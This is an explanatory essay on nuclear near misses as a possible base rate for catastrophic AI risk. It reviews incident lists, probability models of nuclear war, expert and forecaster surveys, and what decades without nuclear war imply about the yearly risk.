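# Nuclear near misses as a base rate for catastrophic AI risk

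## The incidents and the lists that collect them

A nuclear near miss, or close call, is an incident that might have led to the use of a nuclear weapon but did not. Dozens have become known since 1945, including false warnings of missile attack, confrontations at sea and crises in which leaders weighed a nuclear strike. Analysts have compiled lists of these incidents, and some have used them to estimate the yearly probability of nuclear war. People now also cite them in arguments about how likely a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) is, since there are no past AI catastrophes to count. Can nuclear near misses be used to estimate that likelihood?

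The argument uses three terms from forecasting. A base rate is how often a kind of event has happened in the past, used as a starting point for estimating how likely it is in future. The reference class is the set of past cases used to calculate the base rate. A prior is the probability someone assigns to an event before considering the evidence specific to that case. For example, an insurer pricing a policy on a wooden house might take the base rate of fires in wooden houses, the reference class, as its prior and adjust it after inspecting the wiring.

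It is hard to decide what belongs in the class of nuclear crises. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) observes that scholars tend to treat them as a group with a shared logic but disagree about what that logic is. One school holds that nuclear weapons restrain both sides at every stage of a dispute. If that is right, a crisis that died down is roughly what we should expect, not a sign of a narrow escape.

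Many of the incidents involve early-warning systems. Satellites and radars scan for missile launches, and officers judge whether a signal is real and pass it up to a leader who can order a counterattack. Around 2012 the United States and Russia each had some 900 warheads on full alert, ready to launch within minutes or hours, according to *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a report for the London policy institute Chatham House. Many planners believe that high alert strengthens deterrence, but it also makes an accidental launch more likely, as Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) point out in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, a working paper of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI). A leader may have to decide before anyone can confirm that the attack is real. If a state mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches what it believes is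 a counterattack, the result is called inadvertent nuclear war.

### Four incidents

Around 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges near the nuclear-armed Soviet submarine B-59 to force it to the surface. Washington had told Moscow that it would use such charges, but Moscow had not told the submarine commanders. B-59 had been unable to surface and contact Moscow for two days, so its captain, Valentin Savitsky, did not know whether war had begun. He reportedly ordered his crew to ready a nuclear torpedo. Another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, calmed him, and the submarine surfaced. The evidence is mostly crew members' recollections, published some forty years later, which conflict on how close Savitsky came to firing.

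The American false alarm of 9 November 1979 is much better documented. Computers at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a major Soviet strike because a technician had loaded a training tape into a live machine. Missile crews went on high alert and bombers prepared to take off. Officers then checked the radars and satellites, which showed nothing, and ended their threat assessment conference after six minutes. Congress's auditors and two senators wrote reports on the warning system's failures, and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to President Carter. Even so, some details are reported inconsistently. Carter's security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, once took a call telling him that 2,200 missiles were on their way. Lewis and colleagues date the call to 1979 in one chapter and, in another, to June 1980, when a faulty computer chip caused another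 false alarm. According to USA Today's *Cuban Missile Crisis, a misplaced tape* (2022), the watch officer who woke William Perry, then a senior Pentagon official, with news of 200 missiles in 1979 already believed that the computer was wrong, which makes that alarm look less serious.

On the night of 25–26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system mistook sunlight reflected off clouds for five American missiles in flight. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted the warning because a real first strike was unlikely to consist of only five missiles and the system could not find their trails. Protocol required him to report the warning to his superiors at once, because they would have had only eight to ten minutes to retaliate. He judged it a false alarm. Much of this account comes from interviews Petrov gave long afterwards. Lewis and colleagues write that he reported the alarm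 to his superiors as false, but Baum and colleagues write that he declined to report it to them. The difference matters because superiors who know of an alarm can still overrule the officer who dismisses it.

The last of the four incidents happened in peacetime. On 25 January 1995 Norwegian scientists launched a research rocket, a Black Brant XII, to study the northern lights. On Russian radar it looked like a Trident missile fired from a submarine, and officers feared a high-altitude burst meant to blind their sensors ahead of a larger strike. Norway had sent its neighbours a letter five weeks earlier with a launch window and coordinates, but this information apparently never reached the radar crews. President Boris Yeltsin received one of the briefcases through which Russian leaders authorise a launch. He talked by telephone with the chief of the general staff for several minutes, until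 the rocket's track showed that it would land outside Russia. The letter survives, and Yeltsin said the next day that he had activated the briefcase, which is evidence that the alarm was real. We can only guess what he would have done if the rocket had turned towards Russia.

### Three lists

Compilers have counted such incidents for different purposes, and their purposes affect which ones they include. Lewis and colleagues wanted to know what had kept near misses from becoming detonations, and to argue for remedies such as lower alert levels and fewer large exercises in tense periods. They chose 13 cases, from 1962 to 2002, in which someone contemplated using nuclear weapons and nearly did so through misjudgement or misperception. Four of these cases come from October and November 1962. Their criterion excludes accidents with weapons. It also excludes the Berlin crisis of 1961, because they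 think deliberate hedging drove it rather than misperception. A later list by two of the group for a general audience, *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (Lewis and Aghlani, 2016), has one entry fewer only because it merges the NORAD alarms of 1979 and 1980.

The Chatham House report gives no probability of nuclear war and says that nobody will ever be able to quantify exactly how close the world has come. The odds it does include are old military thresholds for accidents. In 1955, for instance, the US Army proposed that a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 of a hydrogen bomb detonating within the United States would be acceptable. Baum and colleagues accordingly class the report with studies that discuss the risk in qualitative terms. Yet the report also says "with certainty" that the probability of nuclear use was higher than expected, which is hard to reconcile with the claim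 that no one can measure it, unless it means only that most people had assumed the probability was negligible.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank concerned with extreme risks from powerful technologies, published a timeline of close calls as a warning to the public. Conn (2016) introduces the timeline, *Accidental Nuclear War*, by claiming that an accident "is bound to occur eventually". Most entries paraphrase or quote other people's collections. These include Eric Schlosser's book *Command and Control* and *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015), in which the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, argues for taking missiles off hair-trigger alert. Conn sets no threshold for what counts as a close call, and the entries range from the B-59 incident to Richard Nixon's depression and a loss of contact with 50 missiles.

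Baum and colleagues built the largest of the three collections, with 60 incidents, one of them the actual nuclear war of 1945. They wanted raw material for a model of 14 routes to nuclear war, though they declined to calculate a probability from it. Their criterion is loose: an incident qualifies if it might have threatened to turn into nuclear war. Sorted by route, the 60 look like this:

| Kind of incident | Entries | Example |
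|---|---|---|
| War or crisis with possible deliberate escalation | 29 | Berlin crisis, 1961 |
| False alarm | 15 | NORAD training tape, 1979 |
| Unauthorised use, or a weapon built by a non-state group | 8 | Soviet coup attempt, 1991 |
| War or crisis with inadvertent escalation | 5 | B-59, 1962 |
| Accident with a weapon | 3 | Two bombs dropped near Goldsboro, North Carolina, 1961 |

Only a quarter of the entries are the false alarms that "near miss" usually brings to mind. Some entries, including some of the false alarms, did not come close to a launch order. One entry is the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo's purchase of an Australian ranch where it hoped to mine uranium. Another, one of the 15 false alarms, is the January 2018 text message that wrongly told people in Hawaii to take shelter from a missile.

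The 60 entries also differ in what they count as one incident. The Cuban missile crisis has an entry, and four incidents within it have their own. The Arab–Israeli war of 1973 appears twice, once for Israel's actions and once for America's. Two of the 13 Chatham House cases, the British bomber alert of October 1962 and the American U-2 spy plane that strayed over Soviet territory on 27 October 1962, have no separate entry. Soviet fighters chased the U-2, and the American fighters sent to escort it home carried nuclear-tipped missiles. Because the list is incomplete and its entries are not all similar or independent, dividing 60 by the number of years since 1945 would not give a sound base rate.

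The lists also share sources, so they don't corroborate one another much. Baum and colleagues drew on the Chatham House report and on the Union of Concerned Scientists, which was also a source for FLI. An incident that appears on all three lists may still rest on an interview with one man.

### How close they came

Lewis and colleagues conclude that the world has been lucky. They argue that a shared belief in deterrence is not the only plausible explanation for the absence of nuclear war, because individuals averted disaster on several occasions, often by disobeying protocol. The French strategist Bruno Tertrais (2017) takes the opposite view in *"On the Brink"—Really?*, which reviews dozens of alleged crises and technical incidents. He concludes that none since the Second World War came close to nuclear war, and that the people in charge of the weapons were, with rare exceptions, careful.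 Baum and colleagues cite both works to show that experts disagree, and do not try to rate how close their 60 incidents came to nuclear war.

Former officials seem to divide in a similar way. In *A Perfect Record*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security organisation, reports that Robert McNamara and William Perry, both former US defence secretaries, stressed the role of luck, while a former Air Force chief of staff called the possibility of a missile launch without the president's authorisation "as close to zero as anything I can imagine". These claims can both be true, because the Air Force chief was talking about unauthorised launches, whereas the danger in a false alarm is that a president authorises a launch.

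Participants' impressions do not settle the matter either. *The Danger of False Peril* (Stigler 2016), an essay on inflated threats, recounts that President Kennedy put the chance of war with the Soviet Union in 1962 at "between one in three and even", then asks how serious the threat was. The Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?* is even more sceptical, and doubts both camps. It argues that historians cannot agree on why the First World War happened, so confident explanations of why a thermonuclear war did not happen deserve little trust.

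Part of the disagreement is about what counts as luck. When an officer doubts a warning of incoming missiles, Lewis and colleagues see luck in who was on duty, while Tertrais sees a careful professional. It is more useful to ask whether another officer would have doubted the warning too. Petrov was covering another man's shift, and Lewis and colleagues think his scientific background let him analyse the data in a way that regular operators could not. They also concede that someone further up the chain of command might have reached the same conclusion.

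The claim about disobedience is weaker than it first appears, at least for these four incidents, because only Petrov clearly broke protocol. In 1979 officers compared the warning with other sensors, which is what the procedure was for. In 1995 Yeltsin and his general waited for better data. Lewis and colleagues themselves say that firing a nuclear torpedo from B-59 required the agreement of three senior officers, so if Arkhipov refused, he was following the rules. The claim about luck is stronger, since time was short in all four incidents, but it is much harder to demonstrate.

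The most dramatic account of the B-59 incident has the least support. Alexander Mozgovoi's 2002 book prints the recollections of Vadim Orlov, an officer on board. Orlov remembered the captain, Savitsky, shouting that they would die but would "sink them all". Savitsky then consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface. A newspaper report of the same year credited Arkhipov with vetoing the launch over the objections of the other two. That version made Arkhipov famous as the man who stopped a nuclear war, but it conflicts with Orlov's memory that Maslennikov helped to dissuade Savitsky. Baum and colleagues take a third account, by the submarine's communications officer, from the historian Svetlana Savranskaya. He agreed that Arkhipov had calmed Savitsky, and thought there had been some danger of an accident, but said that the crew never came close to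 launching the torpedo on purpose.

Sources also disagree on whether the crew could fire without an order from Moscow. Lewis and colleagues say they could, but only if depth charges ruptured the hull or the submarine came under fire on the surface. Practice charges that left the hull intact would have met neither condition, though a frightened captain might have fired anyway.

Estimates of the risk can depend heavily on which version is used. In the comments that accompany FLI's timeline, Janos Kramar, an FLI member, put the chance of disaster on B-59 at about 25 percent, reasoning that two of the three officers had agreed to fire. Only the veto story supports that two-to-one vote, and without it the estimate has no basis. The surviving accounts support only the weaker claim that a captain out of contact with his superiors probably ordered a nuclear torpedo made ready, and other officers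 calmed him. No one knows how close he came to firing it or what Washington would have done next.

### What secrecy hides

These are only the incidents that the public knows about. The public did not learn about B-59's nuclear torpedo for decades, or about Petrov's alarm for years. Governments classify such episodes to protect military secrets, and perhaps also to avoid embarrassment. Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that their cases may be only a small part of the total. They found no reported near misses in China and almost no information about North Korea, and they warn against treating a lack of reports as evidence of safety.

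The known incidents lean towards the United States, which has declassified more than most countries. Ten of the 15 false alarms in GCRI's dataset arose on the American side, and GCRI says it probably caught a larger share of American incidents than of others. Conn describes FLI's timeline as covering only America's declassified events, but it also includes Petrov's alarm and Yeltsin's briefcase. The Chatham House list leans the other way, with the Soviet Union or Russia involved in six of its 13 cases and the United States in four. These counts cannot show which country has run the greater risk, because a country that discloses more of its mistakes will look more dangerous.

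Secrecy can hide reassuring facts too. In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and some Soviet forces raised their alert. When Lewis and colleagues wrote, it was unclear whether Soviet leaders had believed an attack was coming, because Soviet archives had released nothing on how the Politburo or the general staff reacted. One general who served on that staff denied that there had been any war scare in its headquarters. New documents could show that the episode was more dangerous than anyone supposed, or that it doesn't belong on the lists of near misses.

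Minor false alarms may be the largest gap in the lists. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on nuclear command and control, said that they were frequent on the Soviet side. American warning screens showed Soviet missiles heading for North America four times during Carter's presidency alone, according to USA Today. After the 1979 scare, the State Department adviser Marshall Shulman wrote that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that he found the complacency about them disturbing. If crews often saw false alarms and dismissed them each time, there were many more chances for a mistaken launch than the lists suggest, but the average alarm was also much less likely to lead to one.

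## From incidents to a yearly probability of nuclear war

The easiest way to estimate a yearly probability of nuclear war is to count past nuclear wars. There has been one, in 1945, and nuclear weapons were 72 years old when Baum and colleagues wrote in 2018, so the count gives 1 in 72, or about 1.4% a year. They don't trust that number, partly because the conditions of 1945 cannot recur. The United States invented the bomb in the middle of the war and was the only country that had it, so it could attack without fear of nuclear retaliation. Excluding 1945 makes the estimated rate zero, which is no more believable. Counting wars also ignores near misses.

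Engineers have the same problem with machines that have not yet failed. Martin Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, illustrates their solution with the supersonic airliner Concorde. No Concorde crashed until July 2000, so a simple count of crashes before then would have put the risk at zero. But its tyres failed ten to a hundred times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures punctured a fuel tank. A crash then required the leaking fuel to catch fire and the fire to bring the plane down. Multiplying the rate of tyre failures by the probability of each later step would have given a usable estimate of the risk before the first crash.

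Hellman, a Stanford engineer, and others apply this method to nuclear war. They start with the yearly rate of some precursor event that has happened often enough to count, such as a crisis or a false alarm. They then multiply it by a series of conditional probabilities, each of which is the chance of the next step given that the previous one has happened. The product is the annual rate of nuclear war, and a standard formula converts it into a probability over any period:

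P = 1 − exp(−λt)

P is the probability of at least one nuclear war, λ (lambda) is the annual rate, and t is the number of years. The term exp(−λt) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power −λt, and it gives the probability of no war in t years. At a rate of 0.1 a year, P is 9.5% for one year and 63% for ten. When the rate is much smaller than 0.1, the probability for one year is almost the same as the rate.

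### Starting from a crisis over Cuba

In 2008, Hellman published the first such estimate for a crisis between the superpowers. He later explained it in *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, a handout for a Stanford course. To keep the estimate manageable, he considered only one route to war, another crisis over Cuba, and split it into four steps.

| Step | Value | Basis |
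|---|---|---|
| Something happens that could start a Cuban crisis | 0.06 a year | Three such events in 50 years |
| It becomes a crisis | 0.33 | One of the three did |
| Someone uses a nuclear weapon | 0.1 to 0.5 | Judgment |
| Full-scale nuclear war follows | 0.1 to 0.5 | Judgment |

Multiplying the low values gives 0.0002, or 0.02% a year. The high values give 0.005, or 0.5% a year.

The three events were the American deployment of missiles in Turkey, which led to the crisis of 1962, President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and the American plan for missile defences in Eastern Europe. Their number does not affect the crisis rate. Three events in 50 years, one of which became a crisis, give a rate of one crisis in 50 years, and the rate would be the same if Hellman had found two events or ten. The historical half of the calculation therefore rests on 1962 alone. Baum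 and colleagues object that such a small sample calls for a range here too. Hellman concedes that one could argue for a crisis rate of 1% or 4% a year instead of 2%, which would widen the final result to between 0.01% and 1%. He has since merged the first two factors into one, because fewer parameters leave less room for error and unconscious bias.

Hellman based the chance that someone uses a nuclear weapon on estimates from people who had lived through the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put them at about 1 in 100, and another adviser, Douglas Dillon, saw no real risk of a nuclear exchange. Hellman discounted Bundy's and Dillon's views because neither man had known about the nuclear torpedoes on Soviet submarines, or about the battlefield nuclear weapons that Soviet troops had in Cuba to repel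 an invasion. That is a fair reason to raise a low estimate, but Kennedy did not know about these weapons either, so his odds were no better informed. Using Bundy's figure as the low value would cut the bottom of Hellman's range tenfold, to 0.002% a year.

The last factor may make the estimate too low. If Kennedy was already talking about full-scale war, this factor counts the same doubt twice, and without it the range would be 0.2% to 1%. Hellman saw this but kept the factor to avoid seeming alarmist. In a 2008 summary, he called the result a lower bound because it leaves out every crisis that does not involve Cuba, but that is true only if the judgments in it are not too high.

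By 2020 Hellman preferred a cruder estimate that covers all causes. In *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA* (2020), addressed to a committee of the US National Academies, he put the yearly probability of full-scale nuclear war at about 1%, by which he meant anything from 0.3% to 3%. He thought 10% was too high because sixty years had passed without a nuclear war, and 0.1% too low because it would mean the world could carry on as it is for about a thousand years before one.

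His later chapter gives a reason for ruling out 0.1% a year. At a rate of one major crisis every 66 years, there would be about fifteen in a thousand years, and he thinks it likely that at least one would end in nuclear war. But this depends on how dangerous a crisis is, which nobody knows. His ranges from 2008 imply that a crisis has between a 1% and a 25% chance of becoming a full-scale war. At 25%, fifteen crises would almost certainly produce one, but at 1% there would be an 86% chance of none. The estimate of 1% a year includes more causes than the Cuban calculation did, but it uses hardly any new data.

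### Starting from a false alarm

False alarms are much more common than crises, and for a few years the United States published the number of false alarms it had. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) used those counts in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* to model a mistaken launch by the United States or Russia.

They follow an alarm through three levels of conference in the American warning system. When one type of sensor, satellite or radar, detects a possible attack, NORAD calls a Missile Display Conference and its operators investigate. If the other type of sensor seems to confirm the attack, NORAD calls a Threat Assessment Conference. The 1979 false alarm caused by a training tape reached this level but went no further. If NORAD then has high confidence that the attack is real, it calls a Missile Attack Conference, which brings in the president to decide whether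 to launch.

Between 1977 and 1983, the United States held 999 Missile Display Conferences, with yearly totals ranging from 43 to 255. It held two Threat Assessment Conferences in each of three years and none in the other four. As far as is publicly known, it has never held a Missile Attack Conference. The nearest equivalent is Yeltsin's deliberation over the Norwegian rocket in 1995.

Most alarms are thus resolved at the lowest level, but Barrett and colleagues think this filter works less well in a crisis. They cite the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair, who wrote that NORAD in effect gave intelligence about political tension the same weight as a satellite or a radar. In a crisis, then, one false reading could be enough to escalate an alarm. They therefore assume that a low-level alarm in a crisis becomes dangerous if officers cannot explain it before the time for a decision runs out. Officers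 usually need only a few minutes. If they take 3.5 minutes on average, and the times are exponentially distributed as the model assumes, the chance that an alarm is still unexplained after 20 minutes is about 0.3%. But a missile from a submarine near the coast might leave leaders no time to decide, and then every low-level alarm in a crisis would be dangerous.

Barrett and colleagues combine these possibilities in a fault tree, a diagram that starts with the disaster and branches down into the events that could cause it. They multiply the probabilities of events that must all happen, and add the rates of events that would each be enough alone. In calm times, a mistaken launch requires a serious alarm, officers who pass it up to the president, and a president who decides to fire. In a crisis, a low-level alarm that nobody explains in time can take the place of the serious one. The tree also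 includes a terrorist nuclear explosion that one country blames on the other, but this adds little to the total.

Few of the inputs are known precisely, so each one has a range. The rate of US–Russian crises is assumed to be between 0 and 0.06 a year, with 0.02 most likely, which is the same as Hellman's one crisis in 50 years. Each crisis is assumed to last 13 to 30 days. A computer draws a value for every input from its range, calculates the yearly probability of a mistaken launch, and repeats this 10,000 times.

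The most important guess is whether a leader would launch. For calm times there is one relevant case, Yeltsin's, and he did not launch. The formula turns that single case into a spread of possible launch probabilities that averages one in three. For a crisis there is no case, so the model treats every probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which averages one in two. These figures reflect a lack of evidence, and few people who have studied presidents would defend them as predictions. The final answer rises and falls in proportion to them. If a leader in calm times had a 1 in 100 chance of launching, that part of the risk would be about thirty times smaller.

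The simulation gives a median of 0.9% a year and a mean of 2%, with a 90% interval from 0.02% to 7%. The mean is higher than the median because some draws combine several values that raise the risk. If no leader would launch in calm times, the median falls to 0.3% and the mean to 1%. Crises therefore account for about half of the mean risk, even though the average inputs imply that the two countries spend only about 14 hours a year in crisis.

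The same model and data are compatible with yearly probabilities of 0.02%, 0.9% and 7%. Over a century, the chance of at least one mistaken launch is about 2% at the lowest of these, 59% at the middle one and 99.9% at the highest.

These conversions assume that the rate stays constant for a hundred years, but it has varied so far. Hellman thinks the worst month of 1962 probably accounted for more than 10% of all the risk since 1955, though it made up only 0.13% of the time. The formula works equally well with an average rate, but nobody knows what the average will be over the next century, and a disarmament treaty or a new arms race could change it.

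The data are also old, because NORAD stopped releasing its alarm counts in the mid-1980s. Barrett and colleagues had to assume that Soviet and Russian systems behaved like American ones. They advise readers to give more weight to the ranges and overall trends than to particular values. Comparisons between policies are probably more reliable. For example, if both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, and each believed the other was doing so, the median would fall from 0.9% to 0.3%.

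Barrett and colleagues point out that their median is close to Hellman's estimate of about 1%. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, partly because they borrowed his crisis rate. Their estimate also covers only false alarms, while his covers every cause of nuclear war between the two countries. If false alarms alone contribute 0.9%, the total should be higher than 1%.

### Fourteen routes without numbers

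The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), a study for the US Department of Defense, warns that leaving out whole kinds of war makes the risk look smaller than it is. Baum and Barrett, who had developed the false-alarm model with a third colleague, tried to fix this in 2018 with de Neufville by dividing nuclear war into 14 scenarios. In six of them, a state strikes first on purpose after a conflict has escalated, either deliberately or by accident. The conflict is a crisis, a war of the state's own, or a proxy war in which it takes part only to support a state without nuclear weapons. In the other eight, a state wrongly believes that it is already under nuclear attack. Four of those begin with a real explosion that was not an act of war, such as an accident or a terrorist bomb, and four with a false alarm.

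The total rate is the sum of two products:

λ(war) = λ(threat) × P(threat) + λ(false belief) × P(false belief)

Each λ on the right is the yearly rate at which a state faces that situation, and each P is the chance that it then launches. The paper puts no numbers into the equation. According to the paper, doing so would take "considerable guesswork" and would probably give a badly mistaken answer. Its 60 incidents suggest how often some of the scenarios begin, but not how often they would end in war. Estimating that would require judging how close each incident came to war, and historians disagree about this.

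Some of the 14 boxes contain no historical incidents. The paper reports no case of accidental escalation from a proxy war and no near-detonation on foreign soil. The second gap depends on how the incidents were sorted. The paper lists the nuclear-armed American bomber that crashed at Thule in 1968 under "home soil", although Thule is in Greenland, which belongs to Denmark.

Baum and colleagues expect later research to supply the numbers. Their caution is still informative, because two of them were willing to quantify false alarms five years earlier. Official counts existed for false alarms, but most other routes to nuclear war have nothing comparable.

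### What experts and forecasters expect

Another approach is to ask people for the probability directly, without a model. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) report the largest survey of nuclear experts up to that year. They asked 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments, for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster 1%. A sample of the American public said 10%. The median participant spent nine hours on two surveys.

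Williams and colleagues also collected earlier surveys. Converting every answer into a yearly figure, again assuming a constant rate, makes the surveys easier to compare with the models.

| Who answered | Outcome | Median answer | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79 security experts, 2005 | Any nuclear attack | 20% in 10 years | 2.2% |
| 11 nuclear experts, 1997 | Nuclear weapons used in combat | 29% in 50 years | 0.7% |
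| 110 experts, 2024 | At least 10 million deaths | 5% by 2045 | 0.25% |
| 41 superforecasters, 2024 | At least 10 million deaths | 1% by 2045 | 0.05% |
| 12 experts, 2022 | At least a tenth of humanity dies | 8% by 2100 | 0.11% |
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | At least a tenth of humanity dies | 4% by 2100 | 0.05% |

Much of the spread in these estimates comes from differences in what was asked. The experts' figures are lower for worse outcomes, as they should be. The 2005 survey's figure is the highest partly because it counted terrorism, which 79% of its respondents thought was the more likely source of an attack. Anyone who quotes a "yearly probability of nuclear war" without saying which kind of war can be off by a factor of ten or more.

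The superforecasters' figures are harder to explain. They come out at 0.05% a year both for 10 million deaths and for the deaths of a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people. The smaller catastrophe has to be at least as likely as the larger one, and should be much more likely. The two groups had different members, and the earlier one answered in the first year of Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine, so the forecasters didn't necessarily contradict themselves. Still, the matching figures suggest that these forecasts are not precise enough to distinguish the risk of a terrible nuclear war from the risk of one many times worse.

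People generally give lower estimates than the models. The false-alarm model's median of 0.9% covers only one cause and two countries, yet it is more than three times the 2024 experts' figure for all causes and all countries, and 18 times the superforecasters'. The outcomes are not identical, since a mistaken launch might kill fewer than 10 million people, but that can hardly explain the whole gap. The forecasters may be too complacent, but it seems at least as likely that the model's estimate is too high, because it assumes a president who faces a false alarm would launch a third to a half of the time. Hellman's 2008 range for a Cuban crisis, 0.02% to 0.5%, is wide enough to contain both 2024 medians.

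Estimates for a single year can differ even more. In *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, a report from the forecasting platform Metaculus, a team of its best forecasters put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 at 0.35%. They thought an accident or a false alarm was the most likely way for the conflict to turn nuclear. In October of that year, Hellman (2022) wrote in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the world had been playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years before the invasion and was now playing once a year. With a six-chambered revolver, the risk rises from about 1% a year to about 17%, which is nearly fifty times the Metaculus figure.

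Good forecasters can disagree by far more than that. In March 2022 eight people with excellent records estimated the chance of dying in the following month from a Russian nuclear weapon detonated over London. Their highest answer was four million times their lowest, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025). Reporting only the median of such answers hides this disagreement. Nor can anyone check which forecasters are good at this, because a record of accuracy on ordinary political questions does not show that a person can tell a 1-in-1,000 event from a 1-in-100,000 one. Testing that ability would require many cases of nuclear use or near misses.

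To find out where the disagreement comes from, the Carnegie Endowment held three workshops in 2024 with 36 forecasters, nuclear specialists and other experts. Each participant read about imaginary crises set in 2029, all of which began with 25 deaths, and estimated the chance of each step of escalation from there to a nuclear attack on an American state. The answers again varied enormously. Participants disagreed about which paths to nuclear use were most likely, how much the original crisis mattered and, to a lesser extent, whether anyone could control the escalation after a nuclear weapon had gone off. Hellman had no historical data for largely the same steps and had to rely on judgment.

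## What survival and near misses can prove

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 81 years since the bombing of Nagasaki. The chance of this depends on the annual rate of nuclear war. At 0.05% a year, the rate implied by the superforecasters' answers, the chance of 81 years without a nuclear war is exp(−0.0005 × 81), or 96%. At 1% a year, Hellman's estimate, it is 44%. At 7% a year, the top of the range from the false-alarm model of Barrett and colleagues, it is 0.3%. These estimates cover different kinds of nuclear war, but none of them has happened since 1945.

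Suppose that in 1945 someone considered annual rates of nuclear war of 0.05%, 1% and 7% equally likely. To update by Bayes' theorem, they would multiply each prior by the chance of 81 years without a nuclear war at that rate, then rescale the results to add up to 100%. The 0.05% rate would then have a probability of 68%, the 1% rate 32% and the 7% rate 0.2%. The expected rate falls from 2.7% a year to 0.4%, almost entirely because the 7% rate has become so unlikely. The odds favoring 0.05% over 1% move only from even to about two to one. It would take a total of about 315 years without a nuclear war to make them 20 to 1.

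Barrett and colleagues test their own model against the quiet years. They assume that American and Russian warning systems have worked in much the same way since 1975, which gave them 37 years without a mistaken launch. They then look for the yearly probability, u, at which 37 such years in a row would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − u)^37 = 0.05

A model fails the test if its mean is above 8% a year. Theirs has a mean of 2%, so it passes. They admit that the test is weak, since many readers would find 8% a year implausible anyway. By 2026 the run had grown to 51 years, which lowers the limit to just under 6%.

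The test also uses only the mean. At a rate of 7% a year, the chance of 37 quiet years was about 7%, compared with 72% at the model's median rate of 0.9%. If Barrett and colleagues had reweighted their 10,000 simulated rates by how likely each one made those quiet years, the high rates would have counted for less and the mean would have fallen.

The blogger Dynomight, in *datasets that change the odds you exist*, thinks that 62 uneventful years should modestly lower the estimated risk. In Dynomight's analogy, someone who juggles chainsaws every weekend for a few months without an accident has some evidence that it is safe, but not enough to outweigh the strong reasons for thinking it dangerous.

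### Why a longer list changes so little

There are dozens of near misses, so they seem to provide more data. Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to estimate a probability from few or no past cases. If something has happened s times in n trials, the rule puts the chance that it will happen in the next trial at (s + 1)/(n + 2). The formula follows from assuming, before the first trial, that every probability from 0 to 100% is equally likely.

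An online commenter applied the rule twice to a list of 16 close calls between 1953 and 2022. None of the 16 led to a nuclear detonation, so the rule gives a 1/18, or 5.6%, chance that the next one will. Sixteen close calls in 69 years give a 17/71, or 24%, chance of one in any given year. Multiplying the two gives about a 1.3% chance per year of a close call that leads to a detonation. The commenter mistakenly wrote 5.8% instead of 5.6%, which raises the result to 1.4%.

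The calculation looks as if it draws on the history of close calls, but it hardly does. For n close calls in T years, none of which led to war, the yearly probability is:

(n + 1)/(T + 2) × 1/(n + 2) = (n + 1)/[(T + 2)(n + 2)]

With 16 close calls in 69 years, the estimated annual chance of nuclear war is 1.33%. With 60, the size of the largest published list, it is 1.39%. Ignoring the close calls and applying Laplace's rule of succession directly to 69 years without a nuclear war gives 1/71, or 1.41%. Including the 16 close calls therefore lowers the estimate by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

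The number of close calls, n, almost cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. A longer list means that close calls happen more often, but also that each one is less dangerous, since none of them led to war. The rule treats each year as a single trial, so it cannot handle several close calls in the same year, but n cancels in the same way in a version that can.

If the escalation probability, the chance that a given near miss ends in nuclear war, is known from other evidence, then the estimated rate of nuclear war depends heavily on the length of the list. At 10%, 16 near misses in 69 years would imply a rate of 2.3% a year, and 60 would imply 8.7%. But the chance of getting through 60 such incidents without a war would be only 0.2%, so anyone who accepts both the long list and the 10% has to explain why there was no war.

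In a 2021 episode of the podcast Rationally Speaking, quoted in the forum post *nuclear war anthropics*, host Julia Galef said she would have given many of the near misses about a 25% chance of ending in nuclear war. Together, these estimates made the absence of a war so surprising that she began to doubt them. Her guest, the philosopher Toby Ord, agreed that such high figures suggest the estimates are going wrong. If the 13 incidents on the Chatham House list were independent and each had a 25% chance of ending in nuclear war, the chance of getting through all of them without one would be about 2%.

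The false-alarm model contains a similar offset. Barrett and colleagues estimate the chance that officers will pass a serious alarm up to the president from the number of past alarms that went no further, using the same assumption as Laplace's rule. When they tried lower rates of false alarms for the whole period since 1975, the estimated risk fell by a smaller proportion than the alarms did. With fewer alarms, there were fewer cases of officers correctly dismissing one, so the model gave each remaining alarm a higher chance of reaching the president. That higher chance reflects having less data about the officers, who are no more likely to make a mistake than before, so the result doesn't show that fixing a faulty sensor is nearly pointless.

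To learn more from near misses, an analyst needs to know more than how many there were. The analyst also needs evidence of how likely they were to escalate. The details of an incident can provide some, but those details are often disputed.

### Borrowing a ratio from industry

Industries have both accidents and near misses, so they can calculate the ratio between the two directly. Alexey Turchin, who writes about global risks, applies these industrial ratios to nuclear war in *What we could learn from the frequency of near-misses*. Studies in several industries find 50 to 100 near misses for every accident. Other surveys find 300, 600 or 3,000, partly because they define a near miss differently.

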